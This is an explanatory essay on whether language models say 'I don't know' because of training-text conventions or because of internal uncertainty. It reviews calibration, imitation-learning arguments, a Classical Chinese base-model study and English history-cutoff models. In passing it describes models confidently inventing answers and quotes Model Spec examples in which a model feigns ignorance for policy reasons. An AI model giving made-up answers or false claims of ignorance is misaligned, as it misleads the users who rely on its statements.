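# Whether language models learn to say "I don't know" from textual conventions or from their own uncertainty

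## Two explanations of why a model says it does not know

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, sometimes respond to a question by writing that they do not know the answer. One of the two main explanations is that the model reproduces how often people write "I don't know" in that kind of text. The other is that some state inside the model differs between questions it can answer and questions it cannot, and that this state produces the words. The distinction matters to anyone who relies on the model, because an "I don't know" that follows the model's own state carries information about whether its best guess would have been right, while one that follows only the habits of human writers may carry very little.

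TechRadar's *ChatGPT 5 is finally saying 'I don't know'* describes a widely shared example from 18 August 2025. Kol Tregaskes, an X user, had asked ChatGPT, then running OpenAI's GPT-5, whether its virtual machine was in Europe or the United States. After 34 seconds it replied that it did not know and could not reliably find out. Elon Musk called this impressive. Woznicki's *ChatGPT 5 answered "I don't know"* reports that some Reddit users were more sceptical. One asked ChatGPT how far to trust its admissions of ignorance, and it described itself as "generally quite reliable". Another reworded the original question and got the answer that part of the infrastructure is in each place. The self-assessment does not help explain the original reply, because it is also model output that needs explaining. The answer to the reworded question shows at most that wording mattered, and it may have been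 a guess.

According to the *convention account*, models reproduce how often, and where, hedges and abstentions occur in their training text. On this account, GPT-5 imitated dialogues, presumably in its training data, in which an assistant disclaims knowledge of its own hardware. According to the *internal-state account*, the model's internal uncertainty drives the reply. "Internal uncertainty" here means any measurable state of the model that differs between what it knows and what it does not, whether or not the text shows it. On this account, GPT-5 had no usable answer, its internal activity reflected the lack, and that activity produced the reply. The exchange fits both accounts equally well.

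### Basic terms

A language model assigns probabilities to text. Software first breaks the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model then predicts each token from the ones before it and repeats this step to produce a completion, as Lambert (2026) explains in *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training*. Training adjusts the model to give more probability to the token that came next in a very large body of writing.

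A model with only this training is a *base model*. It continues text, so it does not always answer a question. Goldberg (2023) notes in *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* that it may instead produce more questions or a remark on the question's importance, since these also follow questions in real documents. *Post-training* turns a base model into a chat model through further training on example dialogues, ratings or rewards. In Lambert's example, the post-trained model Tülu 3 responds to the unfinished sentence "The president of the United States in 2006 was" with full sentences that name George W. Bush and give the dates of his two terms.

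The quantity that base training lowers is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token, which lecture notes from MIT (2026) write as a sum over the whole text. *Perplexity* rescales that loss into a measure of how surprised the model is per token:

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p(x_i \mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})\right)$$

If a model gives the four tokens of a sentence the probabilities 0.5, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25, their product is 1/64, and the perplexity is the fourth root of 64, about 2.8. Replacing the last token with one of probability 0.01 raises the perplexity to about 6.3. Experimenters can use perplexity as an internal signal. If it is higher for invented events than for real ones, the model holds some information about the difference, even if it never expresses it. The signal is rough because perplexity also rises when the phrasing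 is odd or when a sentence could have continued in many equally good ways.

*Calibration* is agreement between confidence and accuracy. For example, answers held with confidence 0.45 should be right 45 times out of 100 (Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues, 2025, *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty*). Researchers commonly measure it by grouping predictions by confidence and averaging the gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, found that large base models were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions when confidence was the probability the model gave to each option's letter. A well-calibrated model may still be unable to tell its right answers from its wrong ones. If a model is right 60% of the time and says it is "60% sure" of every answer, it is perfectly calibrated, but its stated confidence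 is useless for deciding which answers to check.

A *hedge*, also called an "epistemic marker", is a word or phrase that marks a claim as uncertain. *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (2026) lists "probably", "unlikely" and "doubt that" among common examples. Even people use hedges imprecisely. According to research that Ulmer and colleagues review, speakers and listeners use "possible" for probabilities from 17% to 89%.

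*Abstention* goes further than a hedge: the model declines to answer because it lacks knowledge. In a *policy refusal*, it declines because its developer's rules treat the request as improper, whatever the model knows. The stock phrases differ ("I don't know" and "Sorry, I can't help with that"), but they don't reliably show why the model declined. The Model Spec, in which OpenAI (2025) sets out how its models should behave, includes two examples of replies that plead ignorance for policy reasons. In one, a developer wants to conceal that its bot, Fred, runs on GPT-4 and tells it to say it doesn't know if anyone asks. The approved reply begins "I'm not sure". In the other, a user seeks confirmation that certain chemicals make a weapon, and the approved reply is that the model is not aware of any such application. A researcher who counts phrases would classify both replies as abstention. The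 GPT-5 exchange could also be a policy refusal, since a company might well prefer its chatbot not to discuss where its servers are.

### Why imitation need not produce self-knowledge

When a writer wrote "I do not know" in a training text, the phrase described what that writer knew. A model trained on the text may have learned the answer from another document. It may also lack answers that better-informed writers gave without hesitation. Next-token training does not account for either mismatch.

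A small calculation makes this concrete. Take a genre of question-and-answer text in which 80 of 1,000 answers open with "I do not know", and suppose that the model treats all the questions alike, giving that opening a probability $p$. Its average loss on the choice between this opening and any other is

$$L(p) = -0.08\ln p - 0.92\ln(1-p)$$

The slope of this curve, $-0.08/p + 0.92/(1-p)$, is zero at $p = 0.08$, where the loss is about 0.28. A model that lacked the answer to 300 of the 1,000 questions and abstained at the matching rate, $p = 0.30$, would have a loss of about 0.42. A model that knew nearly everything and abstained 1% of the time would have a loss of about 0.38. Training pushes both models towards 8%, because the formula has no term for what a model knows.

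Leo Gao made the general argument while GPT-3 was still current, in the Alignment Forum post *behavior cloning is miscalibrated*. Behavior cloning means training a system to reproduce what human demonstrators did. Gao's example is asking for information. A demonstrator with more common-sense knowledge than the model rarely needs to ask about such things, so the model learns to ask just as rarely. It still has to imitate what the demonstrator did next, which depended on facts the model never received. In probability terms, if $h$ stands for the missing facts, the model's output follows

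$$P(x) = \sum_h P(x \mid h)\,P(h)$$

Sampling from this distribution is equivalent to guessing a value of $h$ and then acting as if the model had observed it. The model confidently makes something up, and nothing in the output shows that it guessed. When the model knows more than the demonstrator, it makes the opposite error and asks for information it doesn't need. Gao expected the problem to persist in superhuman models, because a better imitator still copies how often someone else asks.

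John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, applied similar reasoning to chatbots in an April 2023 lecture at Berkeley, which the university released as the podcast episode *ChatGPT developer John Schulman on making AI more truthful*. The Decoder reported his main example, in which the post-training data contain a question about the title of the Han Solo spin-off film, with the answer "Solo". If the base model already knows the title, the example teaches it to state what it knows, but otherwise it teaches the model to produce a plausible title without knowing the right one. Training can also teach a model to withhold facts it knows. The people who write the examples generally cannot tell what the model knows. Schulman concluded that imitation can teach a model how to word an admission of ignorance but not when to make one.

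Goldberg wrote a longer version of the argument, which drew some replies. One commenter pointed to OpenAI's InstructGPT results, in which models trained on demonstrations made things up less often than base models, and less often than models trained further on human ratings. Another answered that the second comparison held only for the largest model, and by a small margin. These replies concern whether demonstrations make models invent more, and don't address the narrower point that a loss computed from someone else's words contains no term for the model's own knowledge.

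Both Gao and Schulman looked to reinforcement learning, which scores the model's own answers, because a score for correctness depends on what the model knows. Goldberg suggests a high reward for a right answer, a modest one for abstaining and a heavy penalty for an error. If the rewards are 1, 0 and −3, for example, a model scores better on average by abstaining whenever its chance of being right is below 75%. Much post-training has not rewarded abstaining in this way. Vempala, in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argues that it penalises "I don't know" as much as a wrong answer, and under that rule a guess can never score worse than an abstention. The imitation argument therefore applies most directly to base models. Whether a chat model's "I don't know" reflects its own uncertainty depends largely on whether post-training linked the phrase to what the model doesn't know.

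### The rare-topic confound

The calculation above assumed that the model treats all questions alike, but real models condition on the question. Training therefore moves the probability of "I do not know" towards the rate at which people give that reply to questions of the same kind. People say they do not know more often when the subject is obscure, and models also tend to know little about obscure subjects because they have seen little text on them.

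Suppose 60 of the 80 abstentions are on 200 questions about rare topics and the other 20 are on 800 questions about common ones. The loss is now lowest when the model abstains 30% of the time on rare topics and 2.5% of the time on common ones. Suppose also that the model lacks the answer to 70% of the rare questions and 10% of the common ones, or 220 in all. If it abstains at the human rates and picks at random within each group, about 44 of its 80 abstentions will be on questions it could not have answered. That is 55%, against 22% for the questions overall. To an observer, this looks like a fair degree of self-knowledge, but the model has used only the topic. Goldberg makes a similar point about deliberate training, arguing that teaching a model to say "I don't know" to a certain type of question is a very weak proxy for teaching it to abstain when it lacks the answer.

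In early work on this problem, Kadavath and colleagues trained models to estimate P(IK), the probability that "I know" the answer, before answering. They noted that a model might instead be learning how hard questions are in general. To check, they compared two models of the same design but with different training data, using trivia questions that only one of the two got right. Model A's average P(IK) was 0.463 on the questions only it could answer and 0.408 on those only Model B could. Model B's average was 0.477 on its own questions and 0.409 on Model A's. Each model's estimates therefore reflected something specific to that model, but the difference was only about 0.06.

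Another of their tests keeps the topic the same and changes the information the model is given. A model with 52 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) gave a P(IK) of 18% when asked which state's rodeo hall of fame dated from 2013. The figure rose to 78% when a Wikipedia article on the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame was placed before the question. The rarity of the topic cannot explain the rise, but a simpler cue might, since a relevant article before a question is a visible sign that the question is easier.

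Seo, Lee and Yeo (2025), in *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts*, measured how well the question alone predicts whether a model will answer correctly. They trained a classifier to make this prediction for LLaMA-3-8B using the output of a text encoder with only 22.7 million parameters, too small to hold much factual knowledge. Their measure, AUROC, is the chance that the classifier ranks a question the model gets right above one it gets wrong; guessing scores 0.5. Across six datasets the classifier scored between 0.67 and 0.83 without any access to LLaMA. Its highest score was on ParaRel, where a classifier that read LLaMA's activations reached 0.89. When Seo and colleagues tested on subject areas absent from the classifiers' training, the scores fell to 0.58 for the question alone and 0.70 for the activations. LLaMA's activations do seem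 to carry information about its own knowledge, but most of a high score can come from recognising the type of question. This confound affects claims about internal signals as well as claims about hedges.

### What each account predicts

Three questions separate the accounts, and they can be put to any experiment on the subject.

| Question | Convention account | Internal-state account |
|---|---|---|
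| Is there an internal signal of what the model knows? | There may be, but it plays no part in hedging | There must be |
| Does the output vary with that signal, among questions alike in topic and wording? | No; it varies with genre, phrasing and topic | Yes |
| Does changing the signal change the output? | No | Yes |

An internal signal is thus compatible with both accounts. Chen, Lian and colleagues (2026) trained a model only on Classical Chinese. In *Internal Knowledge Without External Expression*, they report such a signal but still hold that textual convention alone determines how often a model expresses uncertainty. A low rate of hedging is also compatible with both accounts. Ulmer and colleagues cite a March 2025 test by the *Columbia Journalism Review* in which ChatGPT misidentified news articles 67% of the time, hedged in 7.5% of its responses and never declined to answer. ChatGPT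 may have had no usable signal, or its post-training may have taught it to answer regardless.

The rare-topic confound affects the second question, so a convincing test has to compare questions of similar obscurity, some of which this particular model can answer and some of which it can't. Even a clean correlation would not show whether the signal causes the hedge. To test that, experimenters have to intervene, for example by *activation steering*, which means adding a chosen vector to the model's internal activations and observing how its behaviour changes. A positive result still needs careful interpretation, because the added vector might make the words "I don't know" more likely without changing any representation of what the model knows.

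Both explanations can also be partly true of the same model. Convention might determine how often the model says it does not know in a given kind of text, say on 8% of questions, while its own uncertainty determines which questions those are. Base training alone might produce this combination, because if a model's uncertainty helps predict where human authors say they don't know, using it lowers the loss.

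## A model trained only on Classical Chinese

Chen and colleagues gave their Classical Chinese model no post-training, so its behaviour shows what base training produces by itself. They measured the probability the model assigned to true and false statements about Chinese history, and how often its answers contained a hedge. It assigned lower probability to the false statements, yet it hedged less often on questions about things absent from its training text than on familiar ones. These measurements support only part of their conclusion that the model's hedges copy the manners of Chinese courtiers, and that language models do not learn to admit ignorance without further training that teaches them to.

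### The model and its corpus

The model is a Transformer, the standard design for language models, with 318 million parameters. Chen and colleagues trained it from scratch on 1.56 billion tokens of classics, histories and Buddhist sutras. The text takes up about five gigabytes and contains no English letters or Arabic numerals.

Classical Chinese was the written language of Chinese government and scholarship until the early twentieth century. Researchers can therefore test the model on topics that are certainly missing from its corpus, such as mobile phones and Bitcoin. Such topics are hard to find for a model trained on the modern web. The corpus also contains no chatbot dialogues, so the model must have learned any hedging from the old texts and not from the stock disclaimers of an AI assistant.

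An existing model adapted to Classical Chinese would already have been trained on modern text. There are also practical reasons to train from scratch. Li, Hu and Wang (2025), in *Efficiently Building a Domain-Specific Large Language Model from Scratch*, note that general-purpose models often do poorly on Classical Chinese and that it is hard to add the missing knowledge by fine-tuning. The drawback of training from scratch is a small model with little training data. This one was trained on about five tokens per parameter, where a common rule of thumb recommends around twenty, and Chen and colleagues describe it as moderately undertrained.

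### Surprise at invented history

For the first measurement, Chen and colleagues used three sets of 92 statements in the style of the old histories. One set described real events, one described fabricated events, and a third, "semi-fabricated" set described real people doing fictional things. The examples below come from the samples they published.

| Set | Example in translation | Perplexity of the example | Average for the set |
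|---|---|---|---|
| Real | In the fourth year of Zhenguan (630), Taizong ordered Li Jing to attack the Turks | 27.1 | 31.3 |
| Fabricated | In the sixth year of Yuanshou (117 BC), Zhang Qian returned from India and presented the art of flight | 38 | 74.7 |
| Semi-fabricated | In the third year of Yongle (1405), Zheng He sailed to the Western Ocean and brought back the art of flight | 133.7 | 132.8 |

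On average, perplexity was 2.39 times as high for fabricated events as for real ones, and 4.24 times as high for semi-fabricated events. These differences are very unlikely to be due to chance. The p-value, the probability of a difference at least this large if the sets did not really differ, was about 9 in 100 billion for the first comparison and even smaller for the second.

Chen and colleagues take the high figure for semi-fabricated events as evidence that the model encodes facts and does not merely react to odd grammar. The figure is plausibly high because a famous name makes the model's predictions more specific. After "Zheng He", the admiral who led the Ming dynasty's great voyages, the model gives high probability to words about ships and tribute, so it gives a flying device a lower probability than it would after an obscure name.

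The model's continuations did not reflect this surprise. Continuing the Zheng He statement, it wrote that the emperor had the invention tested in the imperial park, where it flew, and that he then rewarded Zheng He with silver and ordered ten flying boats to patrol the sea.

Chen and colleagues also report that the internal distinction grew steadily during training. The evidence for this is much weaker, because they tracked it on only three statements per set, so one unusual statement could change the average a lot.

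### Fewer hedges on unfamiliar questions

The second measurement used questions about matters that the old texts cover and questions about modern inventions. Chen and colleagues generated 30 to 50 answers to each question at each of seven checkpoints (copies of the model saved at successive stages of training) and searched the answers for a list of Classical Chinese hedges. On average, 8.3% of the answers about matters in the old texts contained a hedge, compared with 3.5% of the answers about modern inventions.

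The model usually answered unfamiliar questions with fluent inventions in an old register. Asked what the internet is, it wrote like Qing-dynasty officials discussing manufacture and naval trials. It explained artificial intelligence through Buddhist ideas of wisdom and karma, and Bitcoin through the jade tokens of Zhou-dynasty ritual.

Chen and colleagues call the higher rate on familiar questions a "humility paradox" and attribute it to court manners. In the old texts, an official often opens a reply with the formula 臣愚不知, "this foolish minister does not know", and then gives a detailed and confident answer. Familiar questions resemble the exchanges in which such formulas occur, so the model reproduces the formulas. A question about mobile phones resembles nothing in the corpus, so the model doesn't produce one.

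Historians have described these formulas independently. Nylan and Wilson write in *A Brief History of Daring* that a claim to superior knowledge could seem imperious in early China, so courtesy all but required people to say that they "did not dare to know" (不敢知). Chen and colleagues' list of hedges includes the same phrase. This courtesy was expected most of the powerful and well educated, who often had the best claim to know.

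In another formula, 愚以為, the speaker literally calls himself foolish before giving an opinion. The online dictionary Chinese Notes, in its entry *愚以为 (愚以為) yú yǐwéi*, translates it as "in my humble view" and traces it to a memorial by the third-century minister Zhuge Liang. Zhuge uses the phrase to introduce firm advice that the emperor should consult certain officials on all palace business, great or small, and that this will surely remedy any omissions. The dictionary counts six uses in one chapter of the *Book of Han* and six in one chapter of the *History of Song*, works compiled more than a thousand years apart.

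The habit extended well beyond memorials. According to Kádár (2007), in *On historical Chinese apology and its strategic application*, the rule that speakers should lower themselves and raise the other person already appears in the *Record of Rites*, a Han-dynasty compilation. In one of the novels Kádár studied, an innkeeper calming an angry guest calls himself "this worthless person". In a common formula of apology, the speaker claims to deserve ten thousand deaths. Kádár's examples come from vernacular fiction and drama, which differ from the Classical texts in the corpus, but they show how far from literal such language could be.

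But the formulas were not always empty, and Nylan and Wilson object to scholars who dismiss them as meaningless politeness. In one of their examples, the Duke of Zhou, a revered early statesman, does not dare claim to know whether Heaven had granted the fallen Yin dynasty a fixed term of years. Nylan and Wilson think he had good reason, since no mortal fully understood Heaven's intentions. They also discuss a story in which Confucius asks about everything in the ancestral temple and, when someone mocks his ignorance, replies that asking is the ritual. One traditional reading is that he feigned ignorance, and another is that he worried he might not know every detail. The corpus therefore probably contains real admissions of ignorance in the same words as courteous ones, and counting those words cannot distinguish them.

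### The same tests in English and Japanese

Chen and colleagues repeated both tests on seven existing base models. Four were GPT-2 models of different sizes, which OpenAI trained on English web pages linked from Reddit. The other three were Japanese models from the company rinna, trained on Wikipedia and CC-100, a collection of web text. Each set of historical statements now had 30 items. The hedging test used 10 familiar and 20 unfamiliar questions for GPT-2 and five of each for the rinna models, with 30 answers per question.

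| Model | Parameters | Perplexity, real | Perplexity, fabricated | Perplexity, semi-fabricated | Hedged answers, familiar | Hedged answers, unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classical Chinese | 318M | 31.3 | 74.7 | 132.8 | 8.3% | 3.5% |
| GPT-2 Small | 124M | 26.6 | 45.1 | 68.2 | 5.0% | 3.7% |
| GPT-2 Medium | 355M | 16.4 | 34.4 | 53.2 | 4.0% | 3.7% |
| GPT-2 Large | 774M | 12.0 | 29.7 | 45.4 | 5.7% | 4.2% |
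| GPT-2 XL | 1.56B | 10.2 | 25.7 | 39.5 | 2.7% | 4.7% |
| rinna Small | 110M | 251.8 | 138.3 | 136.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| rinna Medium | 336M | 122.0 | 94.7 | 83.9 | 0.7% | 0.7% |
| rinna 1B | 1.3B | 38.9 | 61.1 | 66.4 | 0.7% | 0.0% |

Perplexities can be compared within a row but not between languages, because the models divide text into tokens differently. In six of the eight models, perplexity was higher for fabricated history than for real history. In the two smallest Japanese models it was lower, though not significantly. Chen and colleagues suggest that models below a certain size don't encode history.

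The reversal also indicates that the sets of statements were not matched for difficulty. If the real statements are harder for a model that has learned little history, the likely reason is their wording, perhaps the many rare names. Differences in wording could contribute to the gap in the other languages too.

But every model in a family received the same statements, so wording cannot easily explain why the gap between real and fabricated events changes with model size. The ratio of perplexity on fabricated events to perplexity on real ones rose from 0.55 in the smallest rinna model to 1.57 in the largest, and from 1.70 to 2.51 across the GPT-2 models. As the models grew, real events became predictable faster than invented ones. We would expect this if the larger models had learned some of the history, and the trend is better evidence for an internal signal than any single ratio in the table.

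None of these seven models hedged significantly more or less on unfamiliar questions than on familiar ones. The GPT-2 models hedged in about 4% of answers to both kinds, and the rinna models almost never did. GPT-2 XL continued the opening "The population of Mars is approximately" with 6.6 billion people and a population density.

### What the perplexity figures measure

Chen and colleagues measured perplexity on the statements they gave the model, before it had produced a word. The figures therefore reflect how unexpected a premise was, whereas the internal-state account requires a signal that the model lacks an answer. Either can occur without the other. A question about the name of Li Jing's grandmother would contain nothing unexpected, yet the model almost certainly couldn't answer it, while a true statement about an obscure county might have quite high perplexity.

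In the published samples, perplexity follows truth only loosely. One semi-fabricated statement, in which a phoenix lands on the altar while Emperor Wu sacrifices at Mount Tai, has a perplexity of 19.9. A true statement about Li Jing's campaign has a higher perplexity, 27.1, presumably because the histories record so many omens that another one is unsurprising. GPT-2 XL also assigns a lower perplexity to the claim that Napoleon was the first person to send an email (7.9) than to the statement that the American colonies declared independence from Britain in 1776 (9.3).

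Phrasing can affect perplexity even more. The Classical Chinese model had no information about the internet or artificial intelligence. The bare question "What is the internet?" has a perplexity of 4,303.5, but "What is artificial intelligence?" has a perplexity of only 65 inside the stock frame "Someone asked: … The answer was:". The frame's predictable words probably lower the perplexity. Averaging over 92 statements reduces some of these effects, but perplexities that overlap this much would be a poor guide to any single question.

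The boundary between the two invented sets is also unclear. A statement that the Han-dynasty envoy Zhang Qian returned from India and presented the art of flight counts as fabricated, although Zhang Qian was a real person. A statement that the poet Su Shi passed the imperial examination and presented the same art counts as semi-fabricated. The difference may be that Su Shi did pass the examination in the year given, while Zhang Qian's return from India is invented. If so, the high average for semi-fabricated events applies to false details that follow a true event, which is a narrower category than the published definition describes.

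A larger limitation is that the study measured surprise and hedging on different material. Chen and colleagues conclude that the model "knows" it does not know but never "says" so, basing the first claim on historical statements and the second on a separate set of questions. They do not report whether a model hedged on the questions that surprised it most, so the study cannot show whether hedging increases with surprise among otherwise similar questions.

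They also sorted the questions by topic without reporting how many the models answered correctly, and a model may not know the answers even when the topic is familiar. When the Classical Chinese model continued the statement about Li Jing's campaign, it had the campaign's hero march into the desert alongside Li Jing, though Li Jing was the hero. GPT-2 XL followed Neil Armstrong's 1969 moon landing with "A year later, in 1972" and a space shuttle launch that took place in 1981. If these models get most familiar questions wrong too, the internal-state account gives little reason to expect more hedging on the unfamiliar ones.

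This may also explain why the conclusions seem to contradict each other. Chen and colleagues say the model distinguishes real from fabricated history internally, but also call it "fundamentally unable to distinguish its own knowledge from its own fabrications". The first claim is about text the researchers supplied and the second is about text the model generated, so perplexity on supplied statements cannot settle the second.

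### What the hedge counts measure

A keyword search for hedges also catches phrases that don't express the writer's own doubt. 不知 ("not know") is as common in narrative as in admissions of ignorance. Nylan and Wilson quote a line from the *Yantie lun*, a Han-dynasty record of a policy debate, which says that people who stay at home do not know the toil of carrying loads. The writer is accusing others of ignorance, but a program searching for 不知 would count the line as a hedge. Familiar questions probably lead the model to tell stories about people more often than questions about Bitcoin do, so this error could explain part of the higher hedging rate on familiar topics.

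The count can also miss doubt that is present. Li and colleagues observe that Classical Chinese authors favoured implicit and allusive expression. A doubt conveyed by allusion contains no keyword, so the count leaves it out. Chen and colleagues call their method crude.

These errors could even hide the pattern that the internal-state account predicts. Suppose courtesy and narrative account for 7.3 of the 8.3 percentage points on familiar questions, but only 1 of the 3.5 on unfamiliar ones. Real expressions of doubt would then rise from 1% on familiar questions to 2.5% on unfamiliar ones, while the total fell by more than half. The published figures neither show that this happened nor rule it out. A reader could find out by sorting the hedged answers by hand into courtesy, narrative and doubt.

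The statistical support for the humility paradox is weak. Its p-value of 0.023 comes from comparing familiar and unfamiliar questions at each of the seven checkpoints, as if these were separate experiments. The checkpoints are successive states of one model, and each resembles the one before. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this and call the effect suggestive.

With seven pairs and an average difference of 4.8 points, a p-value of 0.023 implies a standard deviation of about 4.2 points. If the checkpoints held only as much information as three independent training runs, the same average and standard deviation would give a p-value of about 0.19, which few researchers would treat as evidence of a difference.

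GPT-2 XL, the largest model tested, instead hedged more often on unfamiliar questions, in 28 of 600 answers (4.7%) compared with 8 of 300 (2.7%) on familiar ones. At the familiar rate, 16 of the 600 would have contained a hedge, so the difference is 12 answers. A single question that often drew the word "unknown", one of the English keywords, could have produced all 12.

The difference is not significant (p = 0.33), but the test was too small to show that the model's hedging doesn't depend on familiarity. If the p-value comes from an ordinary two-sided t-test, the data are consistent with a true difference between about −2 and +6 percentage points. At the upper end, GPT-2 XL would hedge about three times as often on unfamiliar questions as on familiar ones.

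The Japanese test is even less informative. It used ten questions per model, and only 3 of the 900 answers across all three models contained a hedge, two on familiar questions and one on an unfamiliar one. The models clearly hedged very little, but three hedges are too few to show any pattern in where they hedged.

Some of the prompts also made an admission of ignorance unlikely. In Chinese writing, authors use "Someone asked: … The answer was:" to pose questions they intend to answer, so a model that continues such a passage well will supply an answer. Statements that break off mid-sentence have the same problem. Given a statement that Napoleon won at Waterloo and retired to a vineyard in France, followed by a comma, GPT-2 XL continued with the year of his death, but few human writers would have continued that sentence with "I don't know" either.

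### How far the conclusions follow

Chen and colleagues write that training conventions "entirely" determine how often a model expresses uncertainty. Testing that claim requires comparing the model's rate of hedging with the rate in its training text, ideally in replies to questions like those in the experiment. They report no count of hedges in the training text and argue instead from the general character of each corpus: courtly modesty in the Chinese classics, occasional hedging on the English web and an encyclopedic tone in Japanese Wikipedia.

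That argument is plausible but incomplete. The rinna models also learned from CC-100, whose web text may not share Wikipedia's tone, so Wikipedia alone cannot explain their near-total lack of hedges. The keyword lists also differ between languages, and a longer list or one with more common words will find more hedges in the same kind of writing. In addition, the Chinese rates are averages over seven checkpoints, while the others come from one finished model each. The differences between 8.3%, 4% and almost zero may therefore partly reflect how the researchers measured hedging.

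Their other main conclusion is that admitting ignorance requires an explicit training signal, such as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a form of post-training based on people's ratings. They describe their results as direct evidence that chat models' refusals come from such training. But all eight models were base models, and the paper reports no experiment that added post-training to any of them. The base models' lack of hedging is consistent with the claim, but it does not show that post-training would produce hedging or that nothing else could. A few sample exchanges in the prompt, in which a speaker answers some questions and admits ignorance on others, might have changed the results without further training.

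Model size is a further limit. Chen and colleagues concede that models above 7 billion parameters might behave differently but think it unlikely, since they saw no sign of change up to 1.56 billion. Their own perplexity results show why that reasoning is risky. The Japanese models did not distinguish real from fabricated history at 336 million parameters but did at 1.3 billion. Someone who had tested only the two smaller models could have used the same argument to predict that the distinction would never appear. Researchers can test the prediction about hedging more directly with much larger models trained only on historical English.

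The most secure finding is that the Classical Chinese model's answers rarely included an admission of ignorance, even on subjects that could not have been in its corpus. On these subjects, 96.5% of its answers contained none of the listed hedges. Some of the remaining 3.5% probably used the listed words out of courtesy or as part of a narrative, so the true rate of such admissions may be even lower. The list may have missed indirect expressions of doubt, but the published samples read as confident invention.

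The evidence that these models register some difference between real and invented history is also fairly strong, because the gap grows with model size. Next-token training gave them that information but didn't lead them to state it often enough to be useful. The humility paradox needs replication in independently trained models, but the formulas behind it are well documented. They are reason enough to check how "I do not know" was used in a model's training text before treating the phrase as a report of ignorance.

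## English models with a historical cutoff date

The Classical Chinese model's failure to admit ignorance may be partly due to its small size. Several English models now allow a similar test on a larger scale. A *history model* is a language model trained only on text written before a chosen cutoff date, so it has no information about later events unless a later document slipped into the corpus. Asking a modern chatbot to pretend that the year is 1913 would not be an equivalent test. Göttlich, Loibner and Voth point out in *History LLMs* that a modern model "cannot forget" later events, whatever the prompt. If it denied having heard of the First World War, it would be pretending.

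*A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) describes TypewriterLM, which has 7.24 billion parameters. Its corpus of 54 billion tokens covers 1700 to 1913, and almost 98% of it comes from books in Harvard's library. The rest includes parliamentary debates, scientific papers and the records of London's central criminal court. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes Talkie-1930, which has 13 billion parameters and learned from 260 billion tokens of English books, newspapers, patents and case law from before 1931. Both models were trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, roughly four times as many as the Classical Chinese model. Other such models include GPT-1900, with 3.29 billion parameters and a cutoff of 1900, and Ranke-4B, a family of models from Göttlich's group with cutoffs between 1913 and 1946.

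A little text from after the cutoff dates still gets into the training data. Luo and colleagues used library records that sometimes date a periodical by the year it began, so later volumes of a mining yearbook founded in 1882 entered the corpus, and TypewriterLM could give 1918 as the year Czechoslovakia became a republic. Talkie has some information about Franklin Roosevelt's presidency, the Second World War and the United Nations. On Hacker News, DGoettlich explained that the Ranke-4B team drops documents whose source seems unreliable about dates and otherwise assumes the latest possible date (vintermann and DGoettlich, 2025).

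### Surprise at later events

Luo and colleagues tested the models on HISTORY-EVENT, a set of 2,344 events from 1700 to 2025 that they took from Wikipedia's timelines. They gave each model the words "What do you think about the following event", followed by a description of the event and its year. They then measured how improbable the model found the description and year, in bits per byte:

$$\text{BPB} = \frac{\text{NLL}}{\ln 2 \times B}$$

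NLL is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the whole text, and $B$ is its length in bytes. A byte holds one English letter or space. Unlike perplexity, bits per byte can be compared between models that divide text into tokens differently.

The base version of TypewriterLM averaged 1.235 bits per byte on events before its cutoff and 1.604 on later ones. Over a text of 100 letters, the difference adds up to about 37 bits, which makes the later text about 130 billion times less probable under the model. Talkie's average rose from 1.138 to 1.605. In the history models that Luo and colleagues plotted by decade, surprise began to rise shortly before the cutoff and stayed higher afterwards.

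For a modern model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, measured surprise stayed roughly flat over the same centuries, so descriptions of recent events are not simply harder to predict. Llama's surprise was also higher for events after its own 2023 cutoff (1.214, against 0.855 for earlier events), although there were only 38 of these. The rise therefore seems to depend on each model's training data.

The score reflects more than ignorance of the event. It includes the year, and a model trained on text from before 1913 will assign a low probability to "1964" whatever happened then. Ten extra bits for the year would add 0.1 to the score of a 100-letter text, more than a quarter of TypewriterLM's average rise. Later events also involve new words and institutions, which can raise the score too.

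Levine and colleagues' results suggest that such changes matter. They measured Talkie's surprise at nearly 5,000 events from the *New York Times* feature "On This Day". Surprise rose for events after 1930, most markedly for those of the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off. If it reflected only an event's absence from the corpus, it would have jumped at the cutoff and stayed level, since events of 1932 and 1965 should be equally absent. The delay probably reflects how much the world had changed from the one the corpus describes, though documents about the 1930s and 1940s that leaked into the corpus may also have lowered Talkie's surprise at events from those decades.

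Instruction tuning, a form of post-training on example requests and replies, barely changed the relative rise in surprise after the cutoff. Average surprise after the cutoff was 1.30 times the average before it in TypewriterLM's base version, and 1.30 and 1.32 times in its two tuned versions. For Talkie, the ratio was 1.41 before tuning and 1.42 after.

### The recall test

Luo and colleagues also asked the models directly. They began each question with "Do you know about the following event", gave the event's description, and asked the model to explain the event and name its year if it knew about it. They had 1,744 questions after removing descriptions that contained a year and questions that a modern model, Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, could not answer correctly.

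Gemini then scored the history models' replies. The strict score required the right year and some correct information that was not in the question. The relaxed score did not require the year. These scores measure knowledge for events before the cutoff and leakage for later events.

| Model | Before cutoff, strict | Before cutoff, relaxed | After cutoff, strict | After cutoff, relaxed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
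| TypewriterLM, base | 0.9% | 6.1% | 0.0% | 0.4% |
| TypewriterLM, tuned on 1,030 examples | 3.6% | 20.5% | 0.0% | 0.3% |
| TypewriterLM, tuned on 287,860 examples | 6.2% | 20.3% | 0.1% | 0.6% |
| Talkie-1930, base | 2.9% | 8.8% | 0.0% | 0.3% |
| Talkie-1930, tuned | 34.5% | 53.3% | 0.0% | 0.9% |
| GPT-1900, tuned | 5.6% | 13.5% | 0.0% | 0.2% |

The base models' scores probably understate their knowledge, since a base model does not always answer a question. For the same reason, a base model's failure to say "I don't know" would mean little.

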